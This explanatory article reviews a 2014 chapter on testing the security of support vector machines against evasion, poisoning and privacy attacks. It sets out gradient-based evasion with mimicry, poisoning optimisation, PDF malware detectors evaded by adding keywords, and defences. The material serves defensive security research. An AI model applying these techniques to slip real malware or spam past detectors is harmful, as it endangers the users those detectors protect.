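# "Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments" (2014), a chapter by Biggio, Corona, Nelson, Rubinstein and others

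## What is the chapter, and how does it say a classifier's security should be tested?

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a book chapter by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, examines how secure support vector machines (SVMs) are when spammers or malware writers manipulate the data they learn from or the data they classify. An SVM is a popular kind of classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes such as legitimate and malicious. Spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors often contain classifiers. The chapter describes a procedure for testing the security of SVMs and applies it to three threats: evasion (disguising a malicious item so the trained classifier lets it through), poisoning (planting bad training data) and privacy breaches (working out confidential training data from the classifier).

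"Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments" is chapter 4 of *Support Vector Machines Applications*, which Springer published in 2014. The authors posted the chapter on the preprint server arXiv in January of that year. Six of the eight, Battista Biggio, Igino Corona, Davide Maiorca, Giorgio Fumera, Giorgio Giacinto and Fabio Roli, worked at the University of Cagliari in Italy. The other two were Blaine Nelson, then at the University of Potsdam, and Benjamin Rubinstein, then at IBM Research in Australia. The authors released their code and data publicly. The Cagliari repository lists 102 Scopus citations for the chapter.

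Nelson earned his doctorate at Berkeley, did postdoctoral work in Germany and spent about seven years on fraud and abuse detection at Google before joining Cisco, according to his Cisco author page, *Blaine Nelson*. He also co-wrote the textbook *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019) with Joseph and colleagues, and the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) with Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues. The report presents a language model for cybersecurity.

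Much of the chapter's material had appeared before. The testing procedure comes from *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), a journal paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli that was already online in 2013. The evasion attack comes from a 2013 conference paper, "Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time", and the poisoning attack from a 2012 one, "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines". The privacy part draws on a 2012 article by Rubinstein, Bartlett, Huang and Taft. Nelson co-wrote the evasion and poisoning papers and the taxonomy of attacks that the testing procedure builds on. He did not co-write the privacy article or the journal paper on the testing procedure, though he is thanked in the latter for his comments.

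The chapter's framework comes from earlier work, in which Biggio, Fumera and Roli set out the same model of the attacker almost item for item. In the third part of the chapter, Biggio and colleagues write that they "summarize our recent work". The abstract is a little misleading, because there they write that they "introduce a formal general framework". Their new contribution is to examine a single type of classifier under all three threats, writing down the assumptions about the attacker in the same format each time.

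### How an SVM reaches a decision

An SVM learns from training examples, each with a list of numbers x (its features) and a label y. In the chapter's security examples, +1 means malicious and −1 means legitimate. The simplest SVM draws a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, where the vector w gives the boundary's orientation and b its offset. If many such boundaries separate the two classes, the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, because wide margins generally go with fewer errors on new data.

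Real classes overlap, so the usual "soft-margin" version lets some points stray over the line at a price. Training then solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point i.

A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. The slack ξᵢ measures how far point i violates that margin, and the parameter C sets how heavily violations count against margin width. Raising C reduces violations but narrows the margin, so the boundary follows individual training points more closely.

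In practice software often solves an equivalent "dual" problem, which assigns each training point a weight αᵢ between 0 and C. The score of a new sample, the discriminant function, is then

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here k is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are. Malicious training points push the score up and legitimate ones pull it down, each in proportion to its weight and its similarity to x. If g(x) falls below zero, the SVM labels the sample legitimate, and otherwise malicious. Training points well clear of the margin have zero weight and drop out of the sum. Points exactly on the margin, which Biggio and colleagues call support vectors, have weights between 0 and C, and points that violate the margin have the maximum weight C. (Many other writers use "support vector" for both of the last two groups.)

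With the linear kernel, k is the inner product of the two feature lists and the boundary is flat. The RBF or Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), allows curved boundaries. It equals 1 for identical samples and falls towards zero with distance, faster when γ is large. In both cases g is an explicit formula, so anyone who has it can calculate which small changes to a sample would lower its score fastest, and the evasion attack uses this calculation.

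### Why ordinary testing is not enough

Machine learning normally assumes stationarity, meaning that the data a classifier is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Cross-validation, the standard way of estimating accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing, depends on the same assumption. Attackers benefit from breaking it. For example, if a filter penalises the word "cheap", a spammer can write "che4p" instead, and the incoming mail no longer resembles the training mail. A good cross-validation score is therefore weak evidence of good performance under attack. The designer can't simply estimate the new distribution in advance, because it depends on what the attacker decides to do.

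Designers have traditionally responded to each new attack by retraining their classifiers. Biggio and colleagues call this the reactive arms race, and their main example is image spam. In 2006 spammers began putting their text into attached images, which text filters could not read. Filter designers ran character recognition on the images and compiled signatures of known spam images. Spammers defeated both measures by adding random noise to the images, and researchers then turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, which Biggio and colleagues say may also be because images took spammers more time to generate and more bandwidth to send.

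If the contest had continued, the chapter argues, spammers could have imitated the visual features of legitimate images, but this would have required more colours and elements, and so bigger files and higher costs. Thinking ahead in this way is a small example of the alternative the chapter recommends, the proactive arms race, in which the designer simulates likely attacks and builds in countermeasures before releasing the classifier. The chapter doesn't claim that this ends the contest. It delays attackers, who need more time, skill and money to find the next weakness, but it can't cover attackers whom the designer failed to imagine. According to a footnote, in certain abstract models a reactive defender who learns from each attack does about as well as a proactive one.

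### Which attacks to consider

The chapter lists possible attacks using a taxonomy that Barreno, Nelson and others developed between 2006 and 2011. It classifies attacks by their influence, the security violation they cause and their specificity. A causative attack interferes with training, whereas an exploratory attack targets the classifier after training. An attack violates integrity if malicious items pass as legitimate, availability if errors become so common that the system is unusable, and privacy if confidential information leaks. The table gives the chapter's examples for a detector of malicious PDF files.

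| | Causative | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Add benign PDFs with malicious features to the training set, so that the detector learns to accept those features | Query the detector with trial PDFs, find out which attributes it reacts to, and redesign the malicious file |
| Availability | Add malware that shares features with ordinary documents, so that the detector blocks legitimate files | Possible in some applications, but "not currently considered to be of interest" |
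| Privacy | Add malicious PDFs with features that identify one author, then check whether the detector flags other PDFs with those features | Probe the detector in the same way without adding anything first |

An attack's specificity ranges from targeted (getting one particular email through) to indiscriminate (getting any spam through). In these terms, the chapter's evasion tests simulate an indiscriminate exploratory attack on integrity, and its poisoning tests simulate a causative attack on availability.

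### The model of the attacker

The framework adds an adversary model to the taxonomy so that testers can work out which attacks to run. The model has four parts: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal combines a type of security violation and a degree of specificity, both taken from the taxonomy, with an objective function, which is a quantity the attacker tries to maximise or minimise. A spammer, for instance, might want to get as many messages as possible past the filter with the fewest changes to their content.

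For knowledge, the tester states how much the attacker has of each of five things:

- the training data, or part of it;
- the features, meaning how the system turns an email or a file into numbers;
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces;
- the parameters of the trained classifier, such as the actual weights;
- feedback, such as the labels the classifier gives to samples the attacker submits.

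The attacker's capability has four components. The first is whether the attacker can change training data, test data or both. The second is whether the attack alters the class priors (the proportions of malicious and legitimate samples). The third is how many samples of each class the attacker can modify, and which ones. The fourth is which features the attacker can change, by how much, and whether some can only change together. The tester needs knowledge of the application to set these feature limits. For example, malware must still run after the attacker has disguised it, which rules out some changes.

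Biggio, Fumera and Roli assume that the attacker is rational and takes the best option available. The attack strategy is therefore the solution to an optimisation problem, which is to get the best value of the objective that the attacker's knowledge and capability allow.

The simulated attack also has to get into the data in the right proportions. Biggio, Fumera and Roli introduce a true-or-false variable A that records whether the attacker manipulated a sample, and write the distribution of features X within a class Y as a mixture:

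p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=true) p(A=true|Y) + p(X|Y, A=false) p(A=false|Y).

Untouched samples keep the original distribution. To build a test set, the tester randomly chooses a class and whether the attacker affected the sample, then draws a sample that matches both. Training and test data can have different mixtures of samples, which ordinary cross-validation doesn't allow. For some poisoning attacks, the tester instead has to add the planted points one at a time, because the best choice for each depends on the points already there.

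### A PDF detector in six steps

The chapter's main worked example is a detector for malicious PDF files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) explains that a PDF file is a graph of objects, and that keywords such as /JavaScript or /OpenAction indicate what each object does. The detector counts how often each keyword occurs and passes the counts to an SVM. The attack relies on adding objects, because the PDF format allows them to be appended without rebuilding the file, whereas removing an object can corrupt it.

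1. Choose a scenario and a goal. The attacker wants malicious PDFs in general to pass as legitimate. A file that only just crossed the boundary would fail again if the designer made the threshold slightly stricter, so the authors assume a more ambitious attacker, who wants g(x) as low as possible.
2. State knowledge and capability. In the strongest version the attacker knows the features and the trained function g, but not the training files. They can alter test files only, cannot change the share of malicious files, modify every malicious test file, and can add keywords but never remove them.
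3. Write down the optimisation problem. If x⁰ is the original list of counts, the attacker minimises g(x) subject to x ≥ x⁰ and d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. The distance d is the total number of keywords added, and d_max is the most the attacker can afford.
4. Build the data sets. The authors split 1,000 files, half of them malicious, into equal training and test sets, and did this five times. The training sets stay as they are, and modified versions replace the malicious samples in the test sets.
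5. Measure the damage. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate files and records the share of malicious files that get through, for each d_max from 0 to 50. At zero this is an ordinary accuracy test. A more secure classifier has a curve that climbs more slowly.
6. Repeat under other assumptions. A weaker attacker, for example, lacks g and trains a surrogate classifier, a stand-in for the real one, on 100 files that they label by querying the detector. The tester can also start again with another scenario, such as poisoning.

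Biggio, Fumera and Roli's procedure had four steps: attack scenario, data model, construction of the data sets, and performance evaluation. The chapter makes the optimisation problem a separate step and adds the repetition at the end. The repetition is arguably the more useful change, because a single run tests the classifier against only one imagined attacker.

### How much should the attacker know?

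The strongest attacker in these tests knows the trained classifier itself. Biggio and colleagues defend this assumption as a worst case. If the simulated attacker knows everything relevant and attacks optimally, a real attacker with the same capabilities can't do more harm, so the test gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. Biggio and colleagues also object to security by obscurity, because a system that is safe only while outsiders don't know its features or learning algorithm may fail badly once they find out, and such details are hard to keep secret. Security tests should therefore usually assume the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

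Real attackers seldom have the trained classifier, and the chapter calls the assumption that they do "potentially too pessimistic". A designer who prepares for an all-knowing attacker may give up accuracy on ordinary data for unnecessary protection. The sixth step addresses this problem, and the chapter considers it more realistic to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and can query the system.

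An experiment by Biggio, Fumera and Roli suggests that an attacker may need even less than this. They tested a network intrusion detector built on a one-class SVM, which learns from normal traffic alone and flags whatever differs from it. The simulated attacker knew the features (the frequencies of byte values in each packet) and the type of classifier, but had no training data, parameters or feedback. The attacker added packets with the same byte frequencies as the planned intrusions to the detector's training data. A real attacker could shuffle the bytes of an intrusion to get a harmless packet with identical features.

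On clean data, an RBF kernel with γ = 0.5 did slightly better than one with γ = 0.01, but it did worse once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the attacker's share passed 30%. A large γ produces a narrow peak in the score around each training point, including the planted ones, so the matching intrusions later count as normal. A designer who looked only at clean-data accuracy would have chosen the more fragile setting. The procedure is meant to inform such design decisions, and here it changes one, though the comparison covers only two values of γ on one data set.

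The same paper gives an example without an SVM, a biometric system that combined face and fingerprint matching and was set to accept one impostor in a thousand. An impostor's chance of being accepted rose to about 10% with a perfect copy of a client's face, and to about 70% with a perfect copy of the client's fingerprint. Many people had assumed that using two traits made such systems inherently harder to fool.

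The worst-case argument, however, requires the optimal attack, and when the boundary is curved the search may find a weaker one. The chapter's method, gradient descent, moves a sample step by step in the direction that lowers its score, and it can get stuck before reaching the lowest point. The measured performance is then better than the true worst case, so a reassuring result may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack was poor. The bound also does not cover an attacker with capabilities that the tester left out. Biggio, Fumera and Roli acknowledge that the results depend on the data set, and that a general framework can offer only high-level guidance on simulating attacks in a particular application.

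### Later versions of the scheme

*Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's survey of the field's first ten years, keeps the model's four parts but makes two main changes. It adds error specificity to the attacker's goal, meaning whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label or any wrong label. This distinction matters only when there are more than two classes. It also groups attackers by knowledge into white-box (full), gray-box (partial) and black-box (little or none beyond the ability to query).

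Maiorca and two colleagues later used the chapter's framework, which they call "well-established", to organise a decade of attacks on PDF malware detectors. All three had worked on the 2014 chapter, so this is weak evidence of wider adoption. An open textbook from Fanshawe College, available through eCampusOntario, is better evidence. It covers the rational adversary and lists the same kinds of attacker knowledge as the chapter, except for the trained parameters.

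The most official successor is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current edition dates from March 2025. A Federal Register notice on AI agents (2026) still refers readers to it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as this edition is titled, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out to unify earlier classifications, and they cite Biggio and Roli's survey as one of them. Their bibliography also lists the SVM evasion and poisoning papers that Nelson co-wrote, but not the chapter or the framework paper, so the framework reached the taxonomy through the survey.

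For classifiers and other predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues keep integrity, availability and privacy as the attacker's three possible goals. They replace "causative" and "exploratory" with the stage of the attack, training or deployment, and reduce the five kinds of knowledge to white-, gray- and black-box. Their white-box attacker is stronger than the one in the PDF tests, since full knowledge now includes the training data and, for what they call adaptive attacks, any defences in place. They list six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, limits on control over labels, and query access. Control of the model and of source code reflect ways of building systems that the chapter hardly considers, such as training shared among many parties and reliance on outside code. NIST's list has no separate items for class proportions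 or limits on particular features, which the chapter says every tester should specify. This fits the list's purpose of standardising terms more than prescribing a test.

The chapter set exploratory availability attacks aside, but Vassilev and colleagues describe one kind, energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a deployed neural network's service through queries alone. Their taxonomy also has a separate branch for generative AI, with a fourth attacker goal, misuse, for attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on what a model may do. That goal doesn't fit easily into the chapter's three types of violation, because someone who gets a chatbot to bypass its safeguards may not be trying to cause a wrong label or an outage, or to learn a secret.

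## How easily can an SVM be evaded once it is trained?

To evade a trained SVM, Biggio and colleagues solve the problem already set out for PDF files, this time for any kind of malicious sample x⁰:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The distance d represents how much the changes weaken the attack, so its definition depends on the application. For spam it is often the number of altered words, because a heavily altered message no longer conveys what the spammer wants to say. Adding keywords to PDF malware weakens the attack because it makes the file larger, and larger files spread more slowly.

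The attacker again aims for the lowest score possible within the limit on changes to the sample, partly so that the sample still evades detection if the threshold is made stricter. A low score also leaves room for error when the attacker has only an imperfect copy of the classifier.

### Following the gradient

The gradient ∇g lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases, and a small step against it lowers the score fastest. Earlier evasion methods covered linear classifiers and some others with simply shaped boundaries. The gradient method works on any classifier whose score function has a computable gradient, which includes SVMs with the usual kernels. For the linear kernel,

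∇g(x) = w,

so the best direction is the same everywhere. For the RBF kernel,

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

A step against this gradient moves the sample away from malicious training points and towards legitimate ones, and nearby points usually have the most influence. When the sample is far from every training point, all the gradient's terms are close to zero, so the gradient is of little use to the attacker.

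The attack repeats a short loop:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from x⁰, and scale it to length one.
2. Move a fixed distance t against it.
3. If the new point is more than d_max from x⁰ or breaks another constraint, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop if the step lowered the objective by less than a small amount ε. Otherwise return to step 1.

(The chapter's listing prints the subtraction in the stopping rule the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would end the attack after the first successful step.)

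Keyword counts in PDF files are whole numbers, so the attacker changes one feature at a time. The attacker picks the permitted change closest to the direction of steepest descent and skips any that would raise the objective.

A toy detector that counts two keywords, with weights (1.0, −0.4) and b = −0.5, shows how this works. A malicious file with counts (2, 0) scores 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Removing the first keyword would lower the score fastest, to −0.5 after two removals. If the attacker can only add keywords, only the second one helps, and each addition lowers the score by 0.4. Three additions give 0.3 and four give −0.1, so the file passes. Ten additions would bring the score to −2.5, which would pass even a much stricter threshold.

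### Imitating legitimate samples

When the boundary is curved, plain gradient descent can leave the sample at a local minimum or on a flat stretch where g is still positive. It can also move the sample into a region with hardly any training data, where nothing has constrained the shape of g and a copy of the classifier may give a low score when the real classifier does not.

Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, which rewards similarity to known legitimate samples:

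E(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate, and it estimates how dense such samples are around x. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence reaches. The weight λ sets the strength of this "mimicry" term, and λ = 0 gives plain descent. The term noticeably affects the path only if λ/(nh) is at least comparable to the range of g.

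Biggio, Corona and colleagues write that mimicry may require more changes but makes the attacker less likely to get stuck before evading detection (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, the online version of the 2013 conference paper).

To demonstrate the difference on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images and altered a "3" until the SVM labelled it a "7". With the plain attack (λ = 0), the score fell quickly, but the altered image looked only faintly like a 7, because making it unlike a 3 was enough to fool the classifier. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and after 500 steps the image looked like a blend of the two digits.

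### The PDF experiment

The main test used the PDF detector and the data splits described earlier. The 500 malicious files came from the public Contagio collection and the 500 legitimate ones from the web. The detector counted occurrences of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100 so that a few extreme files would not dominate.

An attacker with perfect knowledge of a linear SVM almost always evaded it after 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the value of C. Because the gradient of a linear SVM never changes, the attack added the most useful keyword repeatedly until that keyword reached its cap, then moved on to the next. In most cases the first keyword was one found mainly in legitimate files. SVMs with the RBF kernel took more additions to evade, but their error rate also rose as the attacker added more keywords.

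Evasion was only slightly less likely with limited knowledge than with perfect knowledge. The attacker's surrogate classifier learned from only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target, and the results are averages over five surrogates for each target. Labelling the 100 files by querying the target made little difference compared with using their true labels, since the target labelled almost all of them correctly. In a later survey, Maiorca and colleagues report that under limited knowledge most of the classifiers in these experiments, which in the conference paper included neural networks, failed after 30 to 40 additions.

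Mimicry, with λ = 500, had opposite effects on the two kernels. It made evasion of a linear SVM less likely for a given number of additions, because the straight path is already the fastest and moving towards legitimate files diverts the attacker from it. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, mimicry made evasion much more likely under perfect knowledge. Descent without mimicry got stuck at points that the detector still flagged, while mimicry drew samples towards areas full of legitimate files, where g eventually fell lower. Under limited knowledge, mimicry brought no significant gain. The rule against removing keywords also made it hard to imitate legitimate files closely.

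The numbers are less precise than they look on the curves. A test set held roughly 250 legitimate files, and the detector was allowed to wrongly flag 0.5% of them, about one file, so the threshold depends on very few samples. The surrogate's training files also came from the same pool of 1,000 as the target's. A real attacker would have to collect their own, and those might differ from the target's in ways the attacker can't see.

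### From feature values to working files

Biggio and colleagues changed lists of keyword counts but did not build actual PDF files. They argued that turning the altered counts into files would be straightforward, since anyone can add objects to a PDF. That is plausible for simple counts, but it doesn't establish that an altered file would still open and cause harm. Building a matching file is harder when a detector uses features that depend on one another.

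In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov, who had both co-written the 2013 conference paper, tested the method on real files. Their target was PDFrate, an online service that scored uploaded PDFs by the share of its decision trees that classified them as malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its designers had documented 135. Šrndić and Laskov could alter 68 of the documented features by inserting content that PDF readers ignore, though they could only increase 33 of these. Changing one feature often changed others. For example, lengthening a file shifted the relative positions of items inside it. The finished files therefore matched the intended feature values only approximately.

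They altered 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data and used a separate analysis service to check that the files were still malicious. Before the attack, all but three had scored 100%. Gradient descent with the mimicry term lowered the median score to between 29% and 34%, depending on how much the attacker knew. A simpler attack lowered it to between 28% and 42%. For each malicious file, this attack tried 30 legitimate files, copied the feature values of each as far as possible, and kept the version that did best against a local classifier. Gradient descent worked better for an attacker who knew only the features, but copying did about as well once the attacker also had PDFrate's training data and algorithm.

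These results support the attack method more than they measure the weakness of SVMs, because PDFrate is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A forest's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The attackers therefore trained an SVM as a surrogate and followed its gradient instead. The attack moved all the samples far into the SVM's legitimate region, but they still scored around 30% on PDFrate. Whether that counts as evasion depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed as legitimate in every test but one.

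The study also qualifies the chapter's finding about limited knowledge. Šrndić and Laskov collected a second data set of nearly 10,000 files, as an outsider might. An SVM trained on it was 99.5% accurate on files of the same kind but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training data. It labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files legitimate even before they were altered. So 100 files from the target's own pool make a much better surrogate than thousands from elsewhere. Attacks using the poor surrogate still lowered the median score to about 34%, compared with 29% for attacks using one trained on PDFrate's own data. The attacker mainly loses the ability to predict the result. In one test, copied files had a median score of about 18% on the attacker's local version of PDFrate and 37% on the real one.

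Feature-level tests can exaggerate an attack too. PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had simulated an attack that gives the most informative features random values typical of legitimate files, and it severely reduced accuracy. When Šrndić and Laskov built real files for the same attack, it was largely ineffective. They could alter only five of the ten most informative features, and the changes had side effects on other features.

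The best evidence on attacks against an SVM itself comes from *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), which had two targets. One was a local reimplementation of PDFrate. The other was Hidost, an RBF SVM whose 6,087 features record which structural elements a PDF contains. Hidost's designers had reported that it was robust, because the strongest imitation attack they could conceive raised the number of malicious files it missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

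Xu and colleagues searched for evasive files without using gradients. Their program made random insertions, deletions and replacements in a malicious file, ran each variant in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still behaved maliciously, and kept the variants with the best scores for the next round. It found evasive versions of all 500 starting files for both detectors. On one desktop computer, this took about two days for Hidost (five minutes per file) and just under six days for PDFrate.

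Of the 2,859 evasive variants against Hidost, 761 only added features. The rest also removed some, which the chapter had assumed attackers could not do safely. Its simulated attacker was therefore weaker than a real one might be, and attacks stronger than its worst case were possible. But Xu and colleagues gave their attacker a large advantage, unlimited access to the detector's exact score for each variant. Their version of Hidost also performed poorly before the attack, detecting only 502 of 1,384 usable malicious files. The 500 starting files came from those 502.

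### Defences

Biggio and colleagues suggest that a classifier should enclose the legitimate class tightly, so that it treats regions with little data as malicious. Attackers would then have to make their samples resemble legitimate ones, which may be impossible for a malicious file because it must still contain a working exploit. They warn that this approach may raise more false alarms, and their chapter includes no experiment on it. Its success would depend on the features. Xu and colleagues found that PDFrate relied heavily on the number of fonts in a file, because malware authors had seldom included text. Attackers can add fonts without breaking an exploit, so a tight boundary around such a feature would do little to stop them.

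The chapter's second suggestion is to add simulated attacks to the training data. Smutz and Stavrou had proposed the same for PDFrate, and Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that it works when the designer anticipates the right attack. When they trained a classifier on the random-value attack, its accuracy fell below 10% against their own copying attack. Training on the copying attack restored the protection. The method therefore gives little assurance against attacks the designer has not anticipated.

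One defense for linear classifiers is to train them to spread their weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change many features. The attack on the linear SVM was so quick because a few keywords had large weights. Maiorca and colleagues describe work on Android malware in which this kind of training made classifiers much harder to evade. They also describe a later version of PDFrate that labels a file "uncertain" when its component classifiers disagree. This version caught the attacks of Šrndić and Laskov much more often than the original had when its components were decision trees, but a gradient attack evaded it completely when they were SVMs.

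Designers of RBF SVMs can also adjust γ. Han and chapter co-author Rubinstein studied this in detail in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017). They attacked SVMs that distinguished between pairs of handwritten digits, and counted an attack as successful if the SVM mislabelled the image within 30 steps. The table gives their results for the digits 3 and 4, with C fixed at 10,000.

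| γ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacks turning 3 into 4 that succeeded | Attacks turning 4 into 3 that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |

The attack went from always succeeding to often failing, while accuracy barely changed. Against linear SVMs on the same digits, it succeeded every time. The effect was smaller on a spam data set, where attacks that disguised spam succeeded 41.8% of the time at γ = 0.2 and 13.3% at γ = 100. Accuracy there stayed between 91% and 93%.

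In Han and Rubinstein's geometric explanation, a large γ makes each training point's influence fade over a short distance. If the gap between the two classes is wider than that distance, a sample being moved out of one class reaches an area where the gradient is almost zero, and stops there or moves off course. They found that a designer can predict how vulnerable an SVM is, without running an attack, by comparing γ with the distances between support vectors of opposite classes. They do not claim that a larger γ is safer in general, and in the intrusion detector discussed earlier, the larger of two γ values made the classifier easier to corrupt through its training data.

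Even if the attack fails because the gradient vanishes, samples that would evade the SVM may still exist, and the attacker may only need another way to find them. In the 2013 conference paper, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than SVMs, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where descent could hardly begin, and the mimicry term got many samples past the networks. Han and Rubinstein devised a second attack that follows the gradient of the ratio between the scores of the two leading classes. Against SVMs that distinguished all ten digits, with γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. It doesn't work with only two classes, where the ratio is constant, so it doesn't show how well a high-γ malware detector would resist evasion.

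An attacker facing such a detector could train a surrogate with a smaller γ, follow its smoother gradient, and submit the result to the real detector. Han and Rubinstein did not test this, because their RBF surrogates had the same γ as the RBF SVMs they attacked. But the PDFrate study did much the same thing, using a smooth SVM to guide a fairly successful attack on a classifier with no usable gradient. The random search that defeated Hidost needed no gradient. A designer who raises γ and sees gradient attacks fail should repeat the test with a smoother surrogate and a gradient-free search before counting the SVM as more secure.

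## How much damage can a few poisoned training samples do?

Unlike an evasion attack, a poisoning attack changes the SVM itself through its training data. Attackers can seldom edit a training database directly, but they can often add to it. For example, public repositories and honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks) collect malware for training detectors, so an attacker can supply files to them.

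Biggio and colleagues start with one planted point, x_c. The attacker fixes its label y_c in advance, then looks for the features that do the most harm. They measure harm as the SVM's total hinge loss on a validation set, which the attacker keeps separate from the training data:

maximise P(x_c) = Σⱼ max(0, 1 − yⱼ g(xⱼ)), subject to x_lb ≤ x_c ≤ x_ub.

Here g is the score function of an SVM trained on the original data plus the planted point. A sample's hinge loss equals its slack ξ in SVM training, so it grows as the sample's score moves toward the wrong class. The attack uses hinge loss instead of the more direct error count because the count changes in jumps and gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The limits x_lb and x_ub keep each feature in a permitted range, such as 0 to 1 for pixel brightness.

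The planted point x_c doesn't appear in the sum. It affects P only by changing the weights αᵢ and the offset b during training, so the attacker must retrain the SVM to test each new position for x_c. This is called a bilevel problem because the attacker's maximisation contains the defender's minimisation. When x_c is an image with 784 pixels, there are too many possible positions to try them all.

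### Predicting the SVM's response

The solution is to calculate how a trained SVM would respond to a very small movement of the planted point. The calculation assumes that the movement doesn't shift any training point between the SVM's three groups: margin points (weight between 0 and C), error points (weight C) and reserve points (weight 0). Error and reserve points therefore keep their weights, and only the margin points' weights and the bias b can change.

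Two conditions determine how they adjust. Every margin point must stay exactly on the margin, so yᵢ g(xᵢ) = 1, and the weights must still satisfy Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, which is part of the dual problem. Differentiating these conditions with respect to x_c gives a set of linear equations with as many equations as unknowns. Their solution leads to the gradient

∇P = −α_c Σⱼ (Mⱼ ∂Q_sc/∂x_c + ∂Q_jc/∂x_c),

where the sum covers the validation points with non-zero hinge loss. Q is a kernel value multiplied by the two points' labels, so Q_jc = yⱼ y_c k(xⱼ, x_c). The second term in the brackets is the planted point's direct effect on validation point j. The first is its indirect effect: moving x_c also disturbs the margin points (subscript s), and Mⱼ converts the SVM's readjustment into a change at point j. (The chapter prints the formula without the minus sign that its definition of P requires, and with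 a sum over all validation points.)

If the planted point's own weight α_c is zero, the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. The attacker therefore starts well inside the wrong class, by copying a sample from one class and giving it the other's label. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data, copy a sample and flip its label.
2. Retrain with the planted point included. An incremental method can update the previous solution instead of starting again.
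3. Compute ∇P, scale it to length one and move the planted point a small fixed distance along it.
4. If the point has left the permitted range, project it back.
5. Stop if P rose by less than a small amount ε. Otherwise return to step 2.

Retraining also updates the three groups, so the assumption that they stay fixed only has to hold within a single step, which is why the steps are small.

The attack depends on the type of kernel only through the kernel's derivative, so the attacker can work directly on pixels or other input features even when the boundary is curved. Earlier methods of constructing attack points for curved boundaries could specify a harmful point only in the kernel's implicit feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to reach.

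The method guarantees only a local maximum of P. The search climbs to a peak near its starting point, so a different starting sample may lead to a higher one. As with evasion, a tester may therefore measure less damage than the best possible attack would cause.

### From two Gaussians to handwritten digits

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial data with two features. The two classes followed Gaussian distributions with centres three units apart, and each supplied 25 training points and 500 validation points. To check the search, they trained an SVM for each possible position of the planted point and mapped the resulting loss.

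With a linear kernel, the loss kept rising as the planted point moved outward, so the point ended up at a corner of its permitted box. The weight vector of a linear SVM is w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so although the planted point's weight αᵢ cannot exceed C, its contribution to w also grows with the size of its features. With an RBF kernel, the point reached a good local maximum of the loss, which happened to give the highest classification error in the mapped area.

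The main experiment trained a linear SVM with C = 1 to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, the SVM learned from 100 images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs shown, a single planted image raised the error on test data from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started with a mislabelled copy of an image and blurred it towards the class on its false label. The lower part of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a rounded haze. Each error curve starts with the effect of the copy before any optimisation, and most of the damage came after that point.

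These single-image results were the best of five restarts from different samples. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) had reported the same figures from "exemplary runs", without mentioning restarts. In a second experiment, Biggio and colleagues added several attack images one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training and validation sets. To cause an error of 15–20% in this experiment, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data.

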